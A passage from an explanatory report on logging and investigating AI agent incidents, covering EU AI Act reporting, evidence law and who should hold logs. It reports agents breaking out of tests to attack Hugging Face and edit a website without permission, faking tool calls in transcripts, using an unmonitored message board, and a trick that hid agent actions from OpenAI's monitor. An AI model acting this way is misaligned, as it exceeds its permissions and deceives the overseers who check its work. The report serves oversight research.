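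The words "under their control" also leave a gap, because neither the firm nor the health service controls what the model supplier records. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with a bank's developers and compliance staff, using a hypothetical recruitment system built on another company's model. The firm that builds the system is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements but depends on the model supplier for much of the technical evidence. If the supplier provides too little, the deployer also struggles to oversee the system.

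### Monitoring and reporting

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout the system's life. The deployer holds much of that data, and Article 26 requires it to monitor the system too. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

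Suppose a hospital doctor tells the health service on 2 May that the refusal probably contributed to the patient's collapse. The health service must inform the firm immediately. The firm must then report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

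- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The patient's stay in intensive care should qualify, since an indirect link is enough. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 to clarify them. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the draft provides for lighter reporting under the AI Act where another law already requires equivalent reports, as in some regulated industries.

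The firm must report as soon as it has established a link between the agent and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) gives the maximum periods as 15 days in general, ten days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The period starts when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the firm must report by 17 May at the latest.

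The 15-day limit runs from when a company becomes aware of a breach, so it can't shorten the time before that. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations within days of finding its breaches, and the limit would not have shortened the three months before it looked. In the Australian Medicare case, part of OpenAI's delay came after discovery. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. A 15-day limit would have halved that wait. To shorten delays like Anthropic's, the law has to make companies look for breaches. Article 72 does this, but it sets no standard for how thoroughly they must look.

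Most of the agent's wrong refusals would not be reportable. A patient who gets her treatment three weeks late and recovers fully has suffered no serious harm. The provider still has to correct the fault, but the authority might hear about only one wrongly refused patient when the log records hundreds. If the agent mainly refused patients who wrote in a minority language, however, the refusals could become reportable, because they might amount to discrimination and so breach obligations that protect fundamental rights.

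To find the other patients, the authority can make a reasoned request under Article 21 for access to the automatic logs under the provider's control. In the example, the health service holds many of the entries and must cooperate with the authority, so the authority should approach it as well as the provider.

### Stopping the agent without destroying the evidence

The health service wants the earlier version back at once, and Article 20 supports this. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 73(6), as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, also requires the provider to investigate after reporting an incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the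 causes. If the firm replaces the April version, the authority may no longer be able to see the agent make the mistake.

A cautious provider should assume that the restriction covers a rollback, because the same paragraph lists corrective action as part of the investigation. The wording could be read more narrowly, since it restricts investigations, and restoring an old version to protect patients is a remedy.

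Even so, the conflict is limited, because the provider must inform the authorities but the paragraph does not require it to wait for their permission. The European Commission's *Article 73* shows that the first report may be incomplete, so the firm can send a few lines about the patient, the suspected cause and the planned rollback within an hour. The restriction also covers only changes that could affect later findings. If the firm keeps a working copy of the April version and the data it used, the authority can still test that version, and the rollback destroys little evidence.

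The health service can protect patients without starting with a rollback. Within minutes, it can withdraw the agent's permission to refuse patients and pass those cases to staff. If the agent wrongly refuses one patient an hour, leaving it running for the full 15 days that a report may take would lead to another 360 wrongful refusals. Withdrawing the permission leaves the model, the prompt and the agent's notes as they were, and the log records the change. The two companies can then save what a rollback might destroy, starting with whatever changes fastest.

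| What to save | Who holds it | How it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes on patients, and sessions still in progress | Health service | The agent keeps rewriting them, and restoring older notes erases them |
| Patient records and treatment rules, as the agent read them | Health service | Staff correct them while helping the patients |
| Server and network logs | Each company's IT staff | Many servers overwrite them within weeks |
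| Prompt, settings, safety filter and permissions | The firm or the health service | The restored versions overwrite them |
| The model release | Model supplier | The supplier withdraws it, and the firm has no copy of its own |
| Log entries from both versions | The firm and the health service | Automatic deletion after six months |

The authority needs log entries from the earlier version to compare the two versions. Entries from January start to expire in July, when an investigation that began in May may still be under way, so both companies should switch off automatic deletion on the first day of the investigation.

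If the agent is still doing damage, such as deleting patient records, somebody has to stop it before anyone copies anything. Cutting off its credentials and network access stops it and preserves the contents of the machine it runs on. Restarting the machine may erase them, much as resets left gaps in METR's transcripts.

Article 73(6) binds the provider, so a health service that restores an old prompt on its own initiative could destroy evidence without breaking this particular rule. The firm should therefore settle in the contract who copies what before either of them changes anything.

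### What an authority can order

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Article 79 covers systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act and, if it does not, must require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the provider does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. A withdrawal stops further supply. A recall also covers systems already in use and, under the Act, can mean disabling them.

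None of these powers explicitly covers returning to an earlier version. The authority could get much the same result by recalling the April version or accepting a rollback as the provider's correction. Whether the earlier version may run could also depend on whether the rollback is a "substantial modification". After such a modification, the provider needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

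Restoring exactly the version that passed the assessment should not count as a substantial modification. Restoring the old prompt but keeping a newer safety filter might, because nobody has assessed that combination. The firm can reduce this risk by describing its rollback procedure in the first assessment, so that a later rollback is a planned change.

These orders protect future patients more than past ones. Article 20 requires the provider to tell deployers and distributors about a correction, and Article 86 entitles people to have the deployer explain certain decisions. Neither requires anyone to search the log for other patients who were wrongly refused and write to them. That duty would have to come from other law, such as national health law.

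### Rules for the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it covers OpenAI and Anthropic.

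Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The Commission has published a template for the reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The article does not require a continuous record of what a model does. The transcripts that investigators used in 2026 existed because the developers had chosen to keep them.

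The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Before then, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, the AI Office could deal with companies only informally. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how enforcement starts. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Commission sent its first requests on 29 August. One set covered security,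 outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

Article 93 comes closest to a power to order a rollback. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recalling the model inside the health agent would affect far more people than rolling back that one agent, because every other company that used the model would have to replace it too. Going back to an earlier version of the agent would help the firm only if that version ran on a different model.

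### Was the attack on Hugging Face a "serious incident"?

OpenAI reported the July attack to the AI Office, according to Fischer and Presta. By early September the Commission had also received a report from OpenAI about DseWiki, a German website for software developers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers attributed 14,666 edits, made on 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July, to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*.

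In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because the Commission considered what they had volunteered insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays a Euronews report. Euronews ran the headline *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and much of the press called the request an investigation. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) dates the companies' replies to 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quoted a Commission spokesperson who said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could start that month or slip to January. At that point the Commission had opened no formal case and found no breach.

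If it does open one, OpenAI can argue that it had no duty to report the attack. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and arguably did no serious harm to property or fundamental rights. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the code is voluntary and cannot widen the definition in the Act.

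On the wording alone, OpenAI's position seems stronger. It would be weaker if the agents had reached Europeans' personal data, because data-protection law exists to protect a fundamental right. Fischer and Presta write that most known attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data.

The companies can also argue that the Act did not apply because the attacks happened during tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, complain in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that this exclusion leaves people unprotected. The Commission rejects the argument that the Act did not apply. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic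 e OpenAI* said that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

That view makes practical sense, but the exception for real-world testing does not support it well, because it concerns tests that a company plans to run outside the laboratory. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar approach, which treats the incidents as evidence that risk assessment failed during internal research. Relying on the duty to assess risks would also let the Commission avoid the argument over "serious incident", because that duty applies whether or not one has occurred. The exclusion would be harder for OpenAI to invoke for the small share of agents that ran on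 GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in the EU in July.

The AI Office may struggle to check the replies. According to The New Indian Express, it has about 125 staff for all its work, and Benifei considers this nowhere near enough.

### California, New York and Illinois

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Three US states have since passed reporting laws, but Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout by an AI agent. The table compares the state laws with the EU's two regimes.

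| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | In practice 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with models that carry systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
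| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Beginning of 2027 |

The two later laws shorten California's deadline but keep its narrow definition. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Loss of control or theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An autonomous cyberattack below that scale does not qualify.

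A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked tool calls in their own transcripts. Their test was meant to measure hacking skill rather than provoke deception, so a regulator could try to apply this clause, but it would have to show that the small fakes METR found raised the risk of a catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the bar.

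SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require logs of a model's behaviour or independent audits. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the act gives no official the power to order a rollback. Of the laws in the table, only the AI Act's high-risk rules clearly require a log of behaviour, and only the AI Act clearly lets an authority order a withdrawal. The White House accord that six American companies signed in September includes controls and audits, but it is voluntary.

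The victim may also not be told when an incident is reported to an authority. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and those under the AI Act go to national authorities or the AI Office. If an agent broke into a company's systems, the agent's developer could meet either law's reporting duty without telling the company.

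## What has made courts and investigators trust recorded evidence?

Reporting laws can get a log to an authority, but someone still has to decide whether to believe it. Crash investigators, financial regulators and judges have made that decision about older kinds of records for decades. Their experience suggests that trust depends on the quality of the recorder, who holds the record, and what a court assumes when the record is wrong or missing.

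### Flight recorders and blame

An airliner carries one recorder for measurements such as speed and altitude and another for the voices in the cockpit. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, an accident investigation exists only to prevent further accidents, a principle that Winfield and colleagues borrowed for robots. The annex also requires the investigating authority to be independent. In the United States this authority is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reads the recorders in its own laboratory. The airline and the manufacturer may send technical experts but not lawyers, and the Board writes the conclusions itself.

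An aircraft manufacturer cannot choose which minutes of a recording the NTSB hears, but OpenAI chose the first transcripts that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw.

Aviation law also partly restricts what others may do with the recordings. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. A federal statute keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, but the parties can use its factual reports, and a judge may release a voice recording that somebody needs for a fair trial. Speed and altitude data have much less protection. The difference makes sense because pilots would talk less freely if their employers could punish them for what the voice recorder picked up.

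The refund company could similarly divide its log. Staff who approve a version or dismiss an alert would probably explain their reasons more frankly if the company promised not to discipline them for honest mistakes. That reason for protection doesn't apply to the record of what the agent did. Barring customers from using that record would do more damage than the aviation rule does, because lawyers still have the wreckage, maintenance files and flight data after a crash, but the log may be the only evidence after the agent wrongly refuses a refund.

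### Brokers and missing messages

American securities law punishes firms that fail to keep required records. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep their main ledgers for six years and their business messages for three. For many years, firms had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, they have been allowed to keep an audit trail instead, which must show every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and let the firm re-create the original. A senior executive or an outside company must also promise the regulator access to the records.

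Failing to keep a required record is an offence in itself. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 Wall Street firms more than $1.1 billion in total because employees had discussed business by text on their own phones and the firms had not kept the messages. The SEC did not have to prove that any of the messages concealed a fraud.

OpenAI's agents did something comparable with their message board. The board survived because the server stored files anyway and OpenAI copied it in time. A rule modelled on 17a-4 would make the operator responsible for every channel its agents use, including those it never intended them to have.

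The rule would help less with refunds. An inspector who finds a broker's message on a client's phone knows the firm should have a copy, but a refused refund that isn't logged leaves hardly any trace elsewhere. Brokers also need a licence and expect inspections, while an online shoe shop has no comparable regulator reading its records. Unalterable storage, like a hash chain, also doesn't make a record true.

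### The car maker's copy

In 2019 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked vehicle in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, and much of the case depended on data the car had recorded.

Tesla denied having the data. The Spokesman-Review reports that the plaintiffs recovered a chip from the car and gave it to a self-described hacker, who found the data. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its own servers all along.

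Accounts differ over why Tesla got this wrong. Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* gives the company's explanation that it made a mistake and honestly had not thought the data was there. Electrek (2025), a trade site very critical of Tesla here, accuses it of steering the police towards other data, falsely telling them that the recording was corrupted, and inventing an automatic deletion feature to explain why it could not find the file. The published facts establish that the denials were false, but it is harder to tell whether the people who made them knew that.

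In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs had earlier offered to settle for $60 million. The jury held Tesla significantly responsible even though the driver admitted that his phone had distracted him. Tesla denied that its technology had contributed to the crash and asked the judge for a new trial. No one can say how much the missing data added to the award, because the plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people.

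The plaintiffs got the data because the car held traces that Tesla did not control. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, guesses that the plaintiffs' expert used a small memory card behind the dashboard, whose data can go back to the day the owner bought the car. Electrek describes a bit-by-bit copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, made with the court's permission. Koopman advises lawyers to let nobody touch the computer after a serious crash and to keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who handles the evidence.

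Customers of an agent that runs on a company's servers have nothing like that chip, unless the company sends them receipts for its decisions.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Courts put too much trust in records from Horizon, the accounting software that the UK Post Office installed in its branches. The software reported shortfalls that did not exist. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, writes that courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. There had been only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The rise from about eight convictions a year to about 55 after a change of software should have made somebody ask whether the software was at fault. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

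Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required a party relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had worked properly at the relevant times, and that any faults had not affected the output (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). After Parliament repealed the section, courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. In the debate, a member of the House of Lords argued that this presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases.

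A defendant can rebut the presumption. According to the Expert Witness Institute, showing that the software may not have been working correctly shifts the burden back to the party relying on it. But a subpostmaster who saw only an unexplained shortfall on a screen had little evidence of a software fault. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the records of known faults.

According to the technology news site DIGIT, the British government blames the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, rather than on the presumption, and says a new rule could not stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption made those failures much easier. A prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon worked would have needed to produce the fault records or explain their absence.

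Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025) asked for views on the presumption. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported an amendment that would set conditions for admitting computer evidence. Parallel Parliament shows that the presumption was still in place on 10 March 2026, when a speaker called it an "absurdity" and peers discussed changing it through the rules of criminal procedure and whether the civil rules would follow. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes Lord Stockwood, a minister, as wanting to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", which commits the government to very little.

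The Ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. The refund log contains both. The delivery date is copied from stored data, but the model generated the phrase "33 days since purchase". This distinction is awkward, since Horizon's branch accounts also looked like plain records of transactions. The old section 69 would not settle the refund case either. Nobody misused the computer and the order lookup succeeded, so the company could argue that the system worked properly when it refused the claim.

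### How a log gets into court

American federal courts treat whether a record is genuine and whether it is correct as separate questions. Under Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as published by U.S. Courts, a qualified person can certify that a record came from an electronic system that produces an accurate result. The party offering the record then doesn't need an engineer to testify that it is genuine, but must notify the other side. According to the legal journal Judicature, the rule combines an older test for such systems with the procedure for certifying business records.

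Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify a copy of data from a device or file (text reproduced by JD Supra). According to the official note to the rule, quoted by Law Journal Newsletters (2018), matching hashes are reliable proof that the copy is exact. An expert could certify a copy of a crashed car's memory this way, and an auditor could certify a copy of the log from the health agent that refused a patient treatment because it counted 35 days from the wrong date.

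The table shows what a party would need for that log.

| What the party wants to prove | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The copy is exact | The log file that the health service handed over | Matching hashes, certified under Rule 902(14) |
| The system produced the entry | "Refused", dated 5 April | A certificate under Rule 902(13), or a witness who knows the system |
| The recorded fact is true | Referral written on 1 March | The doctor's own records |
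| The agent's conclusion was right | "35 days, too late" | The treatment rules and the date the patient received the referral |

The log of the wrong refusal could easily pass the first two tests because it accurately records a bad decision. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, emphasises that certification under Rule 902(13) establishes authenticity but does not ensure reliability. Authenticity also has a lower threshold, since a party normally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is genuine, whereas an expert's methods must be more likely than not reliable.

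This leaves a gap for AI output. If an expert relies on an AI system, Rule 702 requires the expert to show that the method is reliable, but the rule may not apply to a technician who merely runs the system and reports its answer. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, relays legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin's example that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

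The Committee proposed a new Rule 707 to hold such output to the expert standard. It voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. Public comments were mixed, and in May 2026 the Committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of anything "machine-generated". The new draft normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The accompanying note also calls for judges to review what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A continuous ethical log would help them do this.

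The draft may never become law. The Committee did not put it out for a second round of comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at an October meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. In November, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

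Rule 707 would not affect most of an agent's log anyway. A patient who offers the entry "refused" is using it to prove the act she is complaining about, not asking the court to accept the agent's opinion. The rule would matter more for AI systems that read logs. If the health service offered a monitor's finding that 300 other refusals were correct, the monitor would be taking the place of an expert witness. METR's investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the Hugging Face transcripts. If they testified as experts, Rule 702 would already require them to defend that method, and the other side would presumably start with the mistakes the investigators themselves reported.

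The Committee is also holding a working draft on deepfakes in reserve, partly because only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had reported a dispute about a deepfake. Under the draft, a party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present evidence for the claim. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. This procedure is a poor fit for the transcripts in which OpenAI's agents faked tool calls, because each transcript is a genuine record of a session in which the agent fabricated something.

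### A presumption against whoever withholds the log

European law is about to make withholding records more expensive. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while the old directive continues to apply to earlier ones. It expressly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. People who claim compensation must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

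Suppose the patient in the health example sues the software firm. She shows the court her referral letter, the refusal and her hospital records, which should make her claim plausible. The court must then order the firm to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the firm to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which could matter a great deal with a log of several million entries.

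If the firm does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. If the harm is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. The firm may rebut both presumptions. Even if the firm discloses everything, the court can still presume a defect, or its link to the patient's illness, if she faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it and shows that it is likely. The firm also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the fault first appeared in the April update, because it remains responsible for updates under its control.

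The disclosure duty falls on the defendant. The health service holds many of the log entries but would not normally be a defendant, because it is not the manufacturer, so the patient might need to use other national rules to get its records.

Deletion is a bigger problem because the AI Act lets companies delete many logs after six months, while an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. That right usually ends ten years after the product reached the market. If a firm deletes its April entries in October and the patient sues the next year, the firm can no longer disclose them. The Product Liability Directive does not settle whether a court should treat that deletion as a failure to disclose. A firm that wants to defend itself would be wise to keep its logs for longer.

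The presumption alone would not have solved the problem in the Tesla case either. Tesla denied having the data, and a court cannot easily penalise a company for withholding something until somebody shows that it exists. The plaintiffs needed the chip to show that. With an agent, the outside witness's daily hash could serve part of the same purpose by proving that a log existed.

The directive also covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. A lost refund is none of these, so the shoe customer would have to rely on contract or consumer law. Only natural persons can claim compensation, which rules out Hugging Face and PocketOS.

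### Recording something that can reason about the recorder

An AI agent might behave differently because it is being recorded, as a pilot or broker might, whereas an aircraft engine does not. Pilots know the voice recorder is running, so aviation tries to keep them talking by limiting how others can punish them. AI developers do something similar when they avoid training a model on its reasoning text, because the model then has less to gain from writing what its trainers like to read. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-6 Astra became much better at controlling its reasoning text without, as far as OpenAI can tell, significant direct pressure from such training. Pilots also share the investigators' main goal, since they want to land safely, but a misaligned agent may not share it.

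The brokers who moved their conversations to private phones knew which channels their firms recorded. Fines gave the firms a reason to police their staff, and an operator could face the same pressure over its agents. But the brokers' messages often remained on both the sender's and the recipient's phones. An agent that controls the machine it runs on could try to delete both copies, so a fine for missing records would work only if something outside the agent's reach showed that a record should exist.

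Courts would also lose cross-examination, which they rely on with human witnesses. A lawyer can ask a pilot what she meant by a remark in the cockpit, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules points out that nobody can cross-examine an AI process in that way. The committee suggests that an opponent could instead attack an AI system's output by showing that the system contradicted itself earlier. A log of the agent's other decisions would supply such contradictions, for example a similar claim that version 4.2 paid.

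## Who should hold the log, and who may read it?

Unlike the Tesla plaintiffs, the refund company's customers have no copy of the data that they could recover themselves. The company holds the log, would have to pay for the mistakes the log reveals, and decides what the consumer authority sees. The company could instead leave the log with the software firm that built the agent, the authority, or an escrow body, which is an outsider that holds something for parties who don't trust each other.

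### Four possible custodians

The refund company, as deployer, already has the information a reader needs to interpret the log, including orders, delivery dates and the refund policy. If it keeps the log, nobody has to copy customers' messages anywhere else. But the people maintaining the log would then work for the company that pays the refunds, which has the most to gain from a gap in the log.

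The software firm that developed the agent could find faults sooner if it held the logs. One shop would need about 50 days to tell that the nine extra flags a day from version 4.2 were not due to chance. If 25 similar shops switched to that version on the same day, a firm that held all their logs would need two days. The firm also knows the agent best. But it wrote the faulty version, so it has its own reason to remove an entry, and the shops would be giving their refund figures to a supplier that also serves their competitors.

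An escrow body has no stake in any refusal, and neither the company nor the firm could alter its copy. But it would attract thieves, and each new client would make it a more attractive target. METR holds confidential material from several AI companies, and its *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models in the first and probed METR's public-facing systems in the second. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information.

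A regulator can demand the log without a contract and punish a refusal. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, argues for such a regulator by analogy with nuclear power, where it says the United States set up an independent inspector without waiting for a meltdown. But until 1975 a single American agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and by then a reactor near Detroit had partly melted. A regulator can therefore have a conflict of interest too. It may also lack staff who can read the records, and a government that held every shop's log would know what millions of people had bought and complained about.

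The company could share custody of the log by keeping the readable copy and sending the escrow body an encrypted one, about 4 gigabytes a day. It could split the decryption key among itself, the escrow body and the consumer authority so that any two of them can open an entry. A thief who broke into the escrow body would get unreadable data, and the two outside bodies could still open entries if the company refused to cooperate. The company would have to accept that those two bodies can together read its log without its permission, so every opening should leave a record that the company can see.

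### What outside investigators ask for

Once the log is safe, someone has to be able to interpret it. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR listed what outside investigators would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigations would also remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Because all this could take weeks or months, METR suggested publishing narrower reports first.

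Transcripts are only one item on that list. The refund log can show that version 4.2 counts from the wrong date, but checking whether its training rewarded refusals requires the model supplier's records.

In October 2026 METR proposed a broader assessment of a company's models, which would not have to wait for an accident. The assessor would first survey the recorded misbehaviour, then judge whether that record understates the risk. METR asked for transcripts, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and computing capacity. With checkpoints, an assessor can find out when a fault appeared and test the model in situations that the log doesn't contain. Computing capacity is needed to run those tests and the AI models that read the transcripts.

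The judgement matters because a survey alone would reward poor monitoring. If two companies' agents misbehave equally often, but one company catches 90 per cent of the misbehaviour and the other catches 10 per cent, the second will look better because it records only one-ninth as much.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let it publish promptly, and be open about redactions (passages removed before publication) and limits on access.

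### What the companies have allowed

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tried to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's in-house agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but always had an escort and worked on OpenAI's devices on its premises. They found a trick that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. A count of misbehaviour based on that monitor would have missed anything that happened while it was off.

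OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose that information independently. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

Anthropic loosened its terms for METR within weeks. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing. In November METR published a study of how fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, after seeing internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewing employees.

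That study shows what an outside reader can add. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, which readers of that report alone could not have known.

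They also can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a road map for going faster. That is a serious reason, but a company could give it for hiding almost anything about its training.

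| Outside work | What the company could hold back | What the evaluators could disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
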